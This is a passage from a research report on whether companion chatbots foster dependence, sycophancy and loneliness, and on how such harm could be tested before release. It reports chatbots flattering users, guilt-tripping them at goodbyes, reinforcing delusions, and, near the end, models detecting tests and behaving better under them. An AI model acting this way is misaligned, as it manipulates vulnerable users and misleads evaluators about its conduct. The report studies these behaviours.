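The largest comparison, *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026), covers 106 models released over about four years and tests them on everyday choices, such as what to name a cat. When a user said that one option was better and added "right?", older models tended to agree more than they did with a neutral question, and newer models tended to agree less. But when the user said she had settled on an option and then asked whether it was the better choice, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. Compared with the neutral question, one recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna, agreed 28 points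 less with the first wording and 48 points more with the second.

Newer models appear to have largely overcome sycophancy when tested with the first wording, but not when tested with the second. Parikh also cannot separate the effect of capability from that of model age, because newer models are usually more capable and developers have deliberately trained some of them to flatter less.

The studies may conflict partly because "sycophancy" covers tasks that need different abilities. A model has to work out what a user believes to echo their politics, and has to know that a medical claim is false to reject it. A stronger model should be better at both, so capability could increase political echoing while reducing agreement with false medical claims. Similarly, a more capable companion might be less likely to endorse a dangerous diet but more likely to notice that Maya wanted permission to stay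 at home.

### Persuasion and model size

Research on persuasion gives a clearer estimate of the effect of model size. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 messages on US political issues and showed them to 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Most of the larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which even fairly modest models can do.

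Companion chatbots, however, hold conversations, which persuade better than single messages. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 models. Each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with 1.6 percentage points more change in people's opinions. Among open models that the researchers gave identical conversational training, the increase was 1.8 points.

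Real products seldom differ only in size. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers presumed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need about 160 times the compute to gain as much from size alone. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence also made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

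Hackenburg and colleagues also made a model with 8 billion parameters as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose training had used an estimated 50 times as much compute. They used a reward model to choose the most promising of at least twelve drafts at each turn, much as Chai had done. But their reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so the small model relied on a large one. Chai's reward models were tiny, so its result is better evidence of what a small company could do alone.

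Political persuasion is an imperfect guide to attachment, because someone can change your mind about a policy without making you depend on them. Google DeepMind's manipulation study also found that a model's influence varied a great deal with the topic. In the persuasion trials, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, as did making models warmer in the warmth experiments.

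### Memory, voice and better conversation

Capability could still plausibly matter more in future. A companion that remembers a year of conversations, speaks naturally and understands what its user is feeling should be harder to give up than one that forgets their name. All the long-term evidence comes from models well behind today's best. Kirk and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model from 2024 in short text conversations over a month, which may be weak evidence about the effects of years of nightly calls with a far better model.

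Memory is the feature with the most direct evidence, and the results are mixed. Kirk and colleagues gave half of their participants a model with access to summaries of earlier conversations. This group rated the model's memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 in the other group. Memory made participants see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend, but it mostly had no effect on attachment or wellbeing. Even without it, participants thought the relationship-seeking versions remembered more about them than the distant ones did, so a warm manner may give some of the impression of being known.

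Memory can affect what a model tells people, though. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a paragraph about the user before asking for a reply, and unwarranted agreement rose in every one, by 7 points on average. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. If a better understanding of the profile caused the rise, Claude 4.6 Opus, the more capable model, should have shown the larger increase, but it showed the smaller one. This comparison is not conclusive, because different companies trained the two models.

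Context length, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, seems to matter less than how personal that text is. When the same researchers inserted a long conversation about science and mathematics, unwarranted agreement fell slightly. A personal conversation of the same length raised it by about 2 points, even if it came from a different user. But a longer context makes new kinds of relationship possible, because a model that can take in only a few pages cannot draw on what a user has confided over a year.

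None of these experiments tested voice, which could well deepen attachment. A convincing voice needs technology that did not exist a few years ago, but a provider can buy one and add it to a modest language model. The product would then be more compelling without moving up a capability tier.

Better modelling of individual users is perhaps the most plausible way for capability to increase relational harm. So far, however, information about individuals has made political persuasion only slightly more effective, by less than half a point on average in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues. A companion app has far more information about its user than the attitudes and demographic details used in those trials, so this result may not hold for long relationships.

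Kirk and colleagues also found that, across 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was close to the setting that produced the most attachment in their trial. Capability rose over the same years, so a regulator comparing old and new models would have seen both increase. But the steering experiment changed relationship-seeking without much affecting capability, which suggests that the trend reflects how developers chose to train their models.

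Capability can add to harm indirectly by increasing exposure. People tend to choose the assistant that helps most with their work, and some then start to confide in it. This is a good reason to supervise the most popular assistants, but the number of users is a more direct trigger for supervision than capability.

Capability also includes many distinct skills. A model that is poor at chemistry may be excellent at conversation, because the two depend on different training. The tiers now in use measure skill with weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, so their tests might not detect relational harm even if it rose steeply with social skill. Advocates of a relational tier could reasonably propose a separate test of how well a model reads moods, stays in character and adapts to one person over time.

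### General capability as a predictor

General capability looks like a poor predictor of relational harm among models that can already hold a fluent conversation. Below that level, capability clearly matters. ELIZA could get users to confide in it, but it could hardly have kept someone company for months. GPT-J, or a model much like it, was apparently good enough to hold a vulnerable man's attention for weeks. Above that level, the measured effects of model size are small or inconsistent, while changes in training or instructions have produced large differences between models of the same size.

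These differences are a serious problem for a regulator. The August and October versions of GPT-5 would almost certainly fall in the same capability tier. So would a model before and after warmth training, and all five versions that Kirk and colleagues gave to participants. A regulator who based tiers on general capability would apply the same safeguards to all of them, and none to the small models that Chai used.

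This evidence is stronger against using a capability threshold as a lower limit than against considering capability at all. It mostly concerns attachment, sycophancy and persuasion, which are only steps towards harm, and a future model could fail to fit this pattern. But for now, a provider could reasonably cite it to argue for leaving dependence off its list of systemic risks under the EU's AI Act.

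## How much harm there is, who suffers it and what causes it

The weak link between capability and relational harm matters little unless the harm is substantial and chatbots cause it. Several studies find that people who use chatbots heavily for company are lonelier or less happy than others. But loneliness is also a reason to download a companion app, so heavy use could be a cause of loneliness, a result of it, or both.

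Selection alone can make loneliness much more common among heavy users of a chatbot than among other people. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely, that half of them become heavy users, as do a tenth of everyone else, and that the chatbot has no effect on anyone's loneliness. The town then has 140 heavy users, of whom 50 (36%) are lonely. Among the other 860 people, 50 (6%) are lonely. Heavy users are therefore about six times as likely to be lonely.

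Randomised trials avoid this problem by assigning people to chatbots at random, so that the groups start out alike. But the trials last only days or weeks and mostly involve people who had not sought out a companion. Surveys and chat logs can cover longer relationships and more attached users, but they have the selection problem.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, each combining a mode of conversation (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a type of topic (set personal topics, set impersonal topics or anything the participant liked).

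The table shows differences in scores at the end of the trial, adjusted for scores at the start. Loneliness was scored from 1 to 4, socialising with people from 0 to 5, and the other two measures from 1 to 5. "Problematic use" means excessive or compulsive use.

| Outcome | Neutral voice, compared with text | Engaging voice, compared with text | Personal topics, compared with open-ended | More time per day |
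|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |
| Did chance decide? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column is the weakest evidence in the table, although it looks the most alarming. Participants chose how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from one minute to almost 28. Someone whose month was going badly may have talked to ChatGPT more because of it. The link between heavy use and worse outcomes is therefore a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial.

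The comparisons between voice and text are also limited because they adjust for how long participants talked. People given the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, and people given text for 4.4. If long conversations do harm, an appealing voice could cause harm by making people talk longer, and the adjusted estimates would leave that out. The advantages of voice also faded among people who talked the longest.

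Personal conversations, the closest thing in the trial to using a companion, left people slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than open-ended conversations did. Across all the groups, loneliness and socialising both fell a little over the month. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out holidays or the season as the cause, because every participant used a chatbot.

### Companions compared with other ways to spend the time

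Trials that include people without a chatbot are more useful for judging whether companions help or harm overall. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), participants spent 15 minutes on an assigned activity. Talking to a chatbot lowered their loneliness by about 7 points out of 100, roughly as much as talking to a stranger did. Watching YouTube made no clear difference, and sitting alone made people lonelier. The researchers excluded about half of all recruits, mostly for failing a comprehension question, which left only 54 people in the chatbot group.

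In a larger, week-long experiment, 314 people chatted for 15 minutes each day, while 362 others only answered questions about how lonely they felt. The chatters' loneliness averaged 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 afterwards. Researchers usually consider a drop of this size, about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ from one another), small. More people dropped out of the chatbot group, 23% compared with 14%, but including them gave similar results. Loneliness also declined over the week in the group that only answered questions, so the experiment is good evidence of relief after each chat but much weaker evidence of lasting recovery.

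The relief from loneliness seems to depend on the chatbot's warmth. In a further experiment with 1,381 people, De Freitas and colleagues gave the same underlying model different instructions. It reduced loneliness by 8.7 points when instructed to act as a caring companion and by 2.1 points when instructed to act as an impersonal assistant. Participants who felt heard by the chatbot tended to feel less lonely afterwards. A rule that makes companions colder to prevent attachment might therefore also reduce the comfort they give, because warmth may produce both.

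The benefit was less clear in a three-week trial. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people either talked to Replika or played word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. Replika users wanted company more than the players did after one and two weeks, but not after three. Among people who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 62% of the players were still playing and 22% of the Replika users were still chatting.

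This is reassuring about the average person, though the trial was small. With about 78 people finishing in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of around 0.45 standard deviations or more. That threshold is more than twice the effect that De Freitas and colleagues measured, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. The participants had also been assigned to Replika, and people who choose a companion may be more inclined to become attached.

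Human company may still work better. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), a review of the field, describes a trial by Li and colleagues in which daily texting with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen person. The human pairs had first met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage.

Together, these trials suggest that using a companion is better than spending an evening alone, and perhaps worse than spending it with someone else. The app may therefore help Maya, the student in the earlier example, on a night when nobody has invited her anywhere, but it may harm her if she chooses it over her classmate's dinner.

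### Sycophantic advice

Experiments on sycophancy come closer to explaining how a chatbot could damage a relationship. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot designed either to endorse their behaviour about as often as commercial models do or to avoid endorsing it. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the other group did. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

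They nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The effects on judgement were larger in a second experiment, in which 804 people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain some of the change.

Both experiments measured intentions after a single exchange, so they do not show whether anyone really failed to apologise. The non-sycophantic chatbot may have challenged its users, so some of the difference between the groups could be a benefit of being challenged rather than a harm from being flattered.

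*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, early 2026) reports a trial that addressed both problems. The trial divided 1,364 American adults into four groups, which used a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. The neutral chatbot offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, so comparing it with the sycophantic one isolates the effect of affirmation.

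By the end, users of the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral version (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). But they spent as much time with other people and felt as well understood by them. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the dissatisfaction partly to people comparing the chatbot with their friends, since it made them feel almost as well understood as their friends did.

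So Maya might keep seeing her sister but enjoy it less. Three weeks is too short to tell whether that would be an early stage of withdrawal or a small change that goes no further. Participants also discussed assigned topics on which agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so everyday conversations may have weaker effects. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more than a neutral conversation did. This supports the suspicion that part of the earlier result came from the chatbot used for comparison.

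The best evidence that people can cope with flattery comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In this experiment, 1,500 people made decisions on topics such as investments, donations and public policy. They said which way they were leaning, and then some consulted a chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who consulted nobody. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

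Conlon and Schwardmann think users discounted the flattery and learned from the facts that came with it. A more sycophantic version brought people together less but did not drive them apart. Users also found it less useful and less enjoyable, which fits poorly with another result from Ibrahim and colleagues, in which 55% of 500 people who had tried three styles of chatbot chose to keep using the sycophantic one.

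Sycophancy may have done more damage in one set of experiments than in the other because the advice was about different subjects. A chatbot can tell an investor something she didn't know about risk, but when Maya describes a quarrel, it knows only her side and has few facts with which to correct her. Findings about financial decisions are therefore a poor guide to what companions do, and a rule against all sycophancy would cover many conversations in which sycophancy does little harm.

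### A year of Character.AI use

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest study of companion users, surveyed 1,182 adults in the United States who had already chosen to use Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Participants reported how deeply the chatbots had become part of their daily lives, how much they used them for company, and how much they confided in them.

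Attachment often grew with use. Among the 331 people still using chatbots at the second survey, the number who described them in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who used the app intensively at first were also more likely to use it for company a year later, whatever their original reason for using it.

Heavy use in the first survey did not directly predict lower wellbeing in the second. The link ran through people who kept up their use, who tended to spend less time with others in person and to have lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that companions displace human contact. Their estimate of the effect comes from multiplying two associations, for which they use a scale where 1 would be a perfect match:

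−0.17 (intensity of use and time with people) × 0.14 (time with people and wellbeing) ≈ −0.02

The effect is very small, and the direction of causation is uncertain. The researchers asked about time spent with people only in the second survey, when they also asked about current chatbot use. Someone who had lost touch with friends during the year and then turned to Character.AI would give the same answers as someone whose use of Character.AI had driven her friends away.

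The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the website the researchers recruited them from. The most intensive users were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but if the people harmed most were also the ones who dropped out, no adjustment could fully correct for their absence. A comparison group would also have helped, since wellbeing can change for many other reasons over a year.

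### Farewell messages and donated conversations

The evidence on how the apps behave is stronger than the evidence on what happens to their users. De Freitas's review describes an audit that found guilt appeals and other manipulative replies to users' goodbyes on all five major companion platforms. In an experiment with members of the general public, such messages kept people talking longer.

De Freitas argues that these messages work by making the chatbot seem distressed, which leads users to look after it. Users who leave then give up a source of comfort and also abandon someone who appears to need them. If he is right, guilt appeals should hold attached users more strongly than the participants in the experiment, who were strangers to the chatbot, but nobody has yet tested this prediction. The audit justifies a complaint about the design, but it does not establish that people who receive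 the messages end up lonelier.

Donated conversations show more of the user's side. In the taxonomy study described at the start, Nguyen and colleagues examined 114 conversations from 110 adults. They found at least one sign of emotional overreliance in 63% of the conversations and visible harm in 12 (10.5%).

The first figure sounds worse than it is, because the signs include treating the chatbot as if it had a life of its own, so asking a character about its "life as a spy" counted. The more worrying signs were rare. In five conversations, users said they no longer needed to talk to other people, and in only one did a user describe a compulsion to return. The signs were also concentrated in a few conversations, with five containing 61% of all the messages that showed any. An average across users would hide a pattern like this, in which most people are fine and a few are deeply involved.

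The sample cannot be used to estimate how common such people are. Users volunteered their conversations, and those with the most to hide may have withheld theirs. Among the 63 people whose messages had usable dates, the typical history covered only a few hours, so a harm that takes months to develop was unlikely to appear in most records. The records also leave out anything users did not mention.

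### Delusions and psychiatric cases

There is the least evidence for the most frightening outcome, in which a chatbot draws someone into a delusion. Ibrahim and colleagues point to research by Moore and colleagues that uses chat logs to study "delusional spirals". Logs preserve the order of events, so they might show, for example, that a user mentioned a strange idea once and the chatbot developed it over the next hundred messages.

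Researchers cannot estimate how often things go wrong from logs they collected because something went wrong. These logs also provide little evidence of what would have happened without the chatbot. For example, a person entering a manic episode may stay up all night writing to anyone who answers, and the chatbot's agreement could have started the episode, prolonged it or made little difference.

A psychiatric case record can help with part of this by adding a diagnosis, a medical history and the date symptoms began. It is most persuasive when the patient had no earlier illness and recovered after they stopped talking to the chatbot. Even then, patients often receive treatment around the time they stop, so the treatment may have caused the recovery, and a single case has no comparison.

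### OpenAI's estimates

The only large-scale figures come from a provider. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT's users show signs of serious distress. It gives separate rates for the users active in a week and for messages. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the number of people with signs of suicidal planning was:

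0.15% × 800 million = 0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1.2 million

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |

Applying the message rate for suicidal signs to users would give 400,000 people, a third of the right number. The rows also overlap, because one person can show several signs, so adding them up would count some people more than once.

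These figures measure how many distressed people talk to ChatGPT, whether or not it caused their distress. In any group of 800 million, some will be suicidal in a given week, and some of those will say so to a chatbot. The rate for attachment comes closer to measuring relational harm because the attachment is to ChatGPT itself. But it counts "potentially heightened levels" of attachment, which may not have harmed the user.

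OpenAI also warns that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. When a problem is rare, false alarms can outnumber the cases correctly found. If 1,000 of a million users were planning suicide, a detector that found 90% of them and wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 of the rest would flag 900 people correctly and 999 by mistake. The apparent rate would be nearly double the true one. A detector that missed many of the real cases would instead understate the rate.

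The estimates date from October 2025. Conlon and Schwardmann put ChatGPT's audience in 2026 at a billion people a week, which would raise the first two rows to 1.5 million each if the rates had stayed the same. The rates may well have changed, since OpenAI has released several new models and its audience has grown. Rates published every few months, using the same method, would be far more informative than a single estimate. If attachment rose after a warmer model came out and fell when OpenAI withdrew it, the company would have some evidence that the model was a cause.

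### Minors

De Freitas cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, in which 72% had tried an AI companion and 13% used one daily. About 12% used them for emotional or mental health support and 18% to practise social skills. A third had chosen a companion over a person for a serious conversation, perhaps because they were avoiding people or had nobody suitable to talk to.

There is almost no evidence of how this affects teenagers. The trials described above and the studies of Character.AI users and donated conversations all involved adults. The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine show that some teenagers in severe distress confide in chatbots for long periods, but not how often chatbots make such distress worse.

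The case for special protection of adolescents therefore rests on inference. De Freitas suggests that they are more vulnerable to guilt appeals because their sensitivity to social signals develops before their control over impulses. They are also still learning how to manage friendships, so a companion that never needs an apology could leave them with less practice and less human company. These reasons for caution are plausible, and the stakes are high enough to act on them. But the same uncertainty applies to benefits, and a shy 15-year-old might find it easier to have a difficult conversation with a friend after rehearsing it with a chatbot.

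### People with mental illness

People with mental illness seem most likely to be harmed, but the little trial evidence does not confirm this. Guingrich and Graziano used measures such as mental health conditions, loneliness and self-esteem to identify the more vulnerable participants in their Replika group. These participants reported no greater effect of the chatbot on their social lives than the others did. But there were only 31 of them, and people may not notice such an effect.

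Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, who balanced their two groups for the presence of mental health conditions. People encouraged to discuss their feelings with a chatbot became more attached to it but not more dependent on it. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who tended to avoid their own emotions were lonelier at the end than others who had started out equally lonely. This result was exploratory, and the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the same difference might have appeared over a month without one.

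None of these trials was designed to study people in a psychotic or suicidal crisis, and it would be unethical to give such people a chatbot that might make them worse. Concern about people in crisis rests on individual cases and on how the chatbots respond. De Freitas cites audits in which companion apps often responded inappropriately to depression, anxiety and thoughts of self-harm. A bad reply to someone in crisis is dangerous even if no one can calculate how often it leads to injury.

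In one study cited by De Freitas, however, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped to prevent their suicide. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because it relies on users' own explanations of why they survived, and those who died could not be surveyed. The app may have helped some suicidal users and harmed others, so an average effect near zero would not mean it made no difference to individual users.

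### Isolated adults

Isolated adults have the most to gain from a companion that relieves loneliness, but they may also be harmed the most if it replaces the few people they still see. The findings about them conflict. In the three-week trial of sycophantic advice, people with weak social networks were affected no more than anyone else. But in the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who already socialised little did so slightly less after personal conversations with the chatbot.

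In the Replika trial, participants who wanted company at that moment were more likely than others to see the chatbot as humanlike, but lonelier participants were not. People who saw it as more humanlike reported bigger effects on their relationships, mostly good ones. Loneliness may therefore be the wrong thing to screen for. A provider that screened only for it could overlook a sociable user who has just moved to a new city, as Maya had.

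De Freitas thinks older people who have lost relatives or pets could be especially susceptible to a chatbot that seems to need looking after. This is again an inference. The MIT and OpenAI trial found slightly more emotional dependence among older participants, but the average participant was 40, so it is weak evidence about widowed people in their 80s. A trial that offered isolated older people either a companion chatbot or regular telephone calls from a volunteer would be more useful than another trial comparing chatbots with word games.

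### The harm compared with the severity thresholds

The average effects in these trials are far below OpenAI's severity threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries. They are fractions of a point on questionnaires, and some are benefits. The month-long steering trial by Kirk and colleagues found no measurable change in emotional or social health.

Small effects can add up across a large audience. Suppose sycophancy lowered everyone's satisfaction with their social lives by 0.2 standard deviations, as it did in the three-week trial. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, about 7.4% of people would then be as dissatisfied as the least satisfied 5% are now. Among a billion users, that would be another 24 million people. This would be a serious social problem, but dissatisfaction with one's social life is not a grave injury, even when many people feel it.

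Trials of this size cannot show whether grave injuries reach the threshold. If none of 981 participants suffered a grave injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 327 at the usual 95% confidence level. Among a billion users, that would be about 3 million people. To rule out a rate of 2,000 grave injuries among a billion users, a trial would need about 1.5 million participants and no cases.

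OpenAI's estimates do not settle the question either. If ChatGPT tipped one in every 1,000 of those 1.2 million people towards suicide, it would contribute to 1,200 deaths. If it persuaded the same proportion to seek help in time, it would save as many lives. These rates are hypothetical, and effects this small would be undetectable in any study described here. Neither regulators nor providers can therefore say whether companions meet OpenAI's threshold for severity.

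The evidence is clearer on how quickly harm develops. Flattery can change how someone sees a quarrel within one conversation, but relational harm takes weeks or months to develop. A provider therefore has time to act if it follows its users for long enough to notice the changes.

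## Whether dependence can be tested for before release

Following users takes time, and some may come to harm while the provider is still collecting data. A regulator who wants to prevent that needs a test that a product can pass or fail before it goes on sale. Without such a test, an official has no basis for putting a product in a tier or refusing it a licence.

Dependence is harder to test for than weapons knowledge. An evaluator can ask a model how to fix a failed step in growing a pathogen and compare its answer with an expert's. A correct answer is equally dangerous no matter who asks, and giving it once is enough to show that the model can. Dependence takes weeks to develop, varies from user to user and, as in Maya's case, may not be visible in any single reply. An evaluator also cannot ethically make lonely people dependent on a product in order to test it.

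### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got past the company's checks.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which diluted the other signals used in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable replies. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did.

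OpenAI used four main kinds of check at the time. Automated tests covered skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as chat and personality. Experts talked to the model in what the company called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and with questions on subjects such as suicide. A small number of users tried the new model in an A/B test, which compares two versions by users' ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

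The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the launch process. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, although they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI decided to rely on the test results over their impressions.

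By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early.

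This commitment goes further than OpenAI's capability tiers, which leave out dependence. But it has no pass mark, and OpenAI decides for itself when a problem is serious enough.

The episode also shows why popularity is a poor test. A model that made people dependent might do very well in an A/B test, because they would use it more and rate it highly. In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Dependence is also harder to notice than sycophancy, which a user can recognise in one reply, so three days would have been far too short to reveal it.

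### Graded replies

The simplest test is to give a model a difficult message or conversation and grade its reply. OpenAI introduced a test of this kind for emotional reliance in October 2025. Another language model checks whether a reply breaks the company's policy on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. GPT-5's share of acceptable replies rose from about half to nearly all with that month's update.

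The size of an improvement can depend on who grades it. Using automated grading, OpenAI found about 90% fewer unacceptable replies in difficult mental-health conversations after the same update, while experts found 39% fewer than from GPT-4o. The two figures do not contradict each other, because each compares the updated model with a different older one, but a regulator setting a pass mark would have to choose which grading to use.

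In September 2026 OpenAI released a broader test, MentalHealthBench, built with more than 80 licensed mental-health experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies, which left a gap in knowledge about other conversations, such as those about everyday stress or a difficult relationship. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that the test has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted marking criteria. With about four criteria per conversation, a grader could record both that a reply was kind and that it never suggested talking to anyone else.

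This is much closer to what people say to companions. But the test still grades only what a model writes, so no marking criteria would show that Maya had stopped answering her sister.

### Simulated users

Another method is to have a language model play the user, so that the conversation develops in response to the tested model's replies. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for its September 2026 system card, simulated users tried over long conversations to provoke bad replies about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. The score was the share of Astra's messages that complied with OpenAI's policies, under which a model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age.

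Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three areas. It also improved on emotional reliance in separate tests for users under 18, where the rules are stricter and prohibit romantic role-play. OpenAI still reports on emotional reliance a year after introducing the measure. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, includes both kinds of test.

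A companion can score highly per message and still fail many times. Suppose 99% of its messages comply with the policy and it sends a user 30 messages an evening. Over 90 evenings, 27 of its 2,700 messages would break the policy. If those 27 were pleas for the user to stay in, they could matter a great deal. No one can work out the real number from OpenAI's scores, because these test cases are also deliberately difficult.

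OpenAI's scores are also hard to compare with those of Anthropic or Google, because OpenAI grades its models against its own policies. Independent evaluators such as Transluce offer better comparisons. In August 2026, Transluce published results for 77 model variants from eight developers, including all three companies. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between the models and 157 simulated users, and automated judges scored them for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with over 30 clinical experts. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

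Transluce also had special access that let it compare the companies' consumer apps with the developer interfaces that most evaluators use. The apps showed banners with crisis resources but were otherwise not generally safer. This suggests that tests through the developer interface are a reasonable guide to a general assistant, but a companion app adds its own persona, so it needs to be tested as a finished product. Transluce studied suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania, so its results do not rank the companies on emotional dependence.

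Another outside test, Scale AI's DistressBench, was less reassuring. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, reports that in about 35% of the test's conversations, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised that a user was in distress but did not refer them to a service such as a suicide hotline. They did worst in longer conversations, where they tended to offer sympathy instead. These results do not contradict Transluce's finding that newer models had become better at connecting people with human support, because a model can improve considerably and still fail often.

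Other benchmarks are meant to measure a model's wider influence on people's lives. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, combines 809 measures from 26 benchmarks and applies them to simulated conversations with ten models. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. They differed by 38.6 points in how well they avoided harm, but by only 15.9 in how helpful they were. A regulator who averaged the two scores would miss much of the difference that matters for safety. The rankings changed with the benchmark, the user's age and the weight given to each measure, so the choice of weights could decide which products passed.

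Human experts agreed with ImpactBench's automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. If two graders would agree half the time by chance, the judge achieved two-thirds of the possible improvement on chance:

(0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.67

That is good enough to compare models across thousands of conversations, but weak grounds for refusing a licence to a product that narrowly fails.

Simulated conversations are also short. Transluce's averaged about 20 messages, and The Decoder reports that Spiral-Bench, which tests whether models reinforce delusions, runs for 20 turns. Maya might send that many messages in one evening. Evaluators could run longer simulations, but a language model playing a lonely student does not lose sleep or become attached, and its character withdraws from friends only if someone has instructed the model to play it that way. The evaluator therefore has to assume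 how people respond to the chatbot, which is what a test for dependence needs to find out.

Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, which OpenAI lists among the limitations of its alignment tests for Astra. If a model treats a simulated lonely user more carefully than a real one, its score will be too high.

### Classifiers for one-sided attachment

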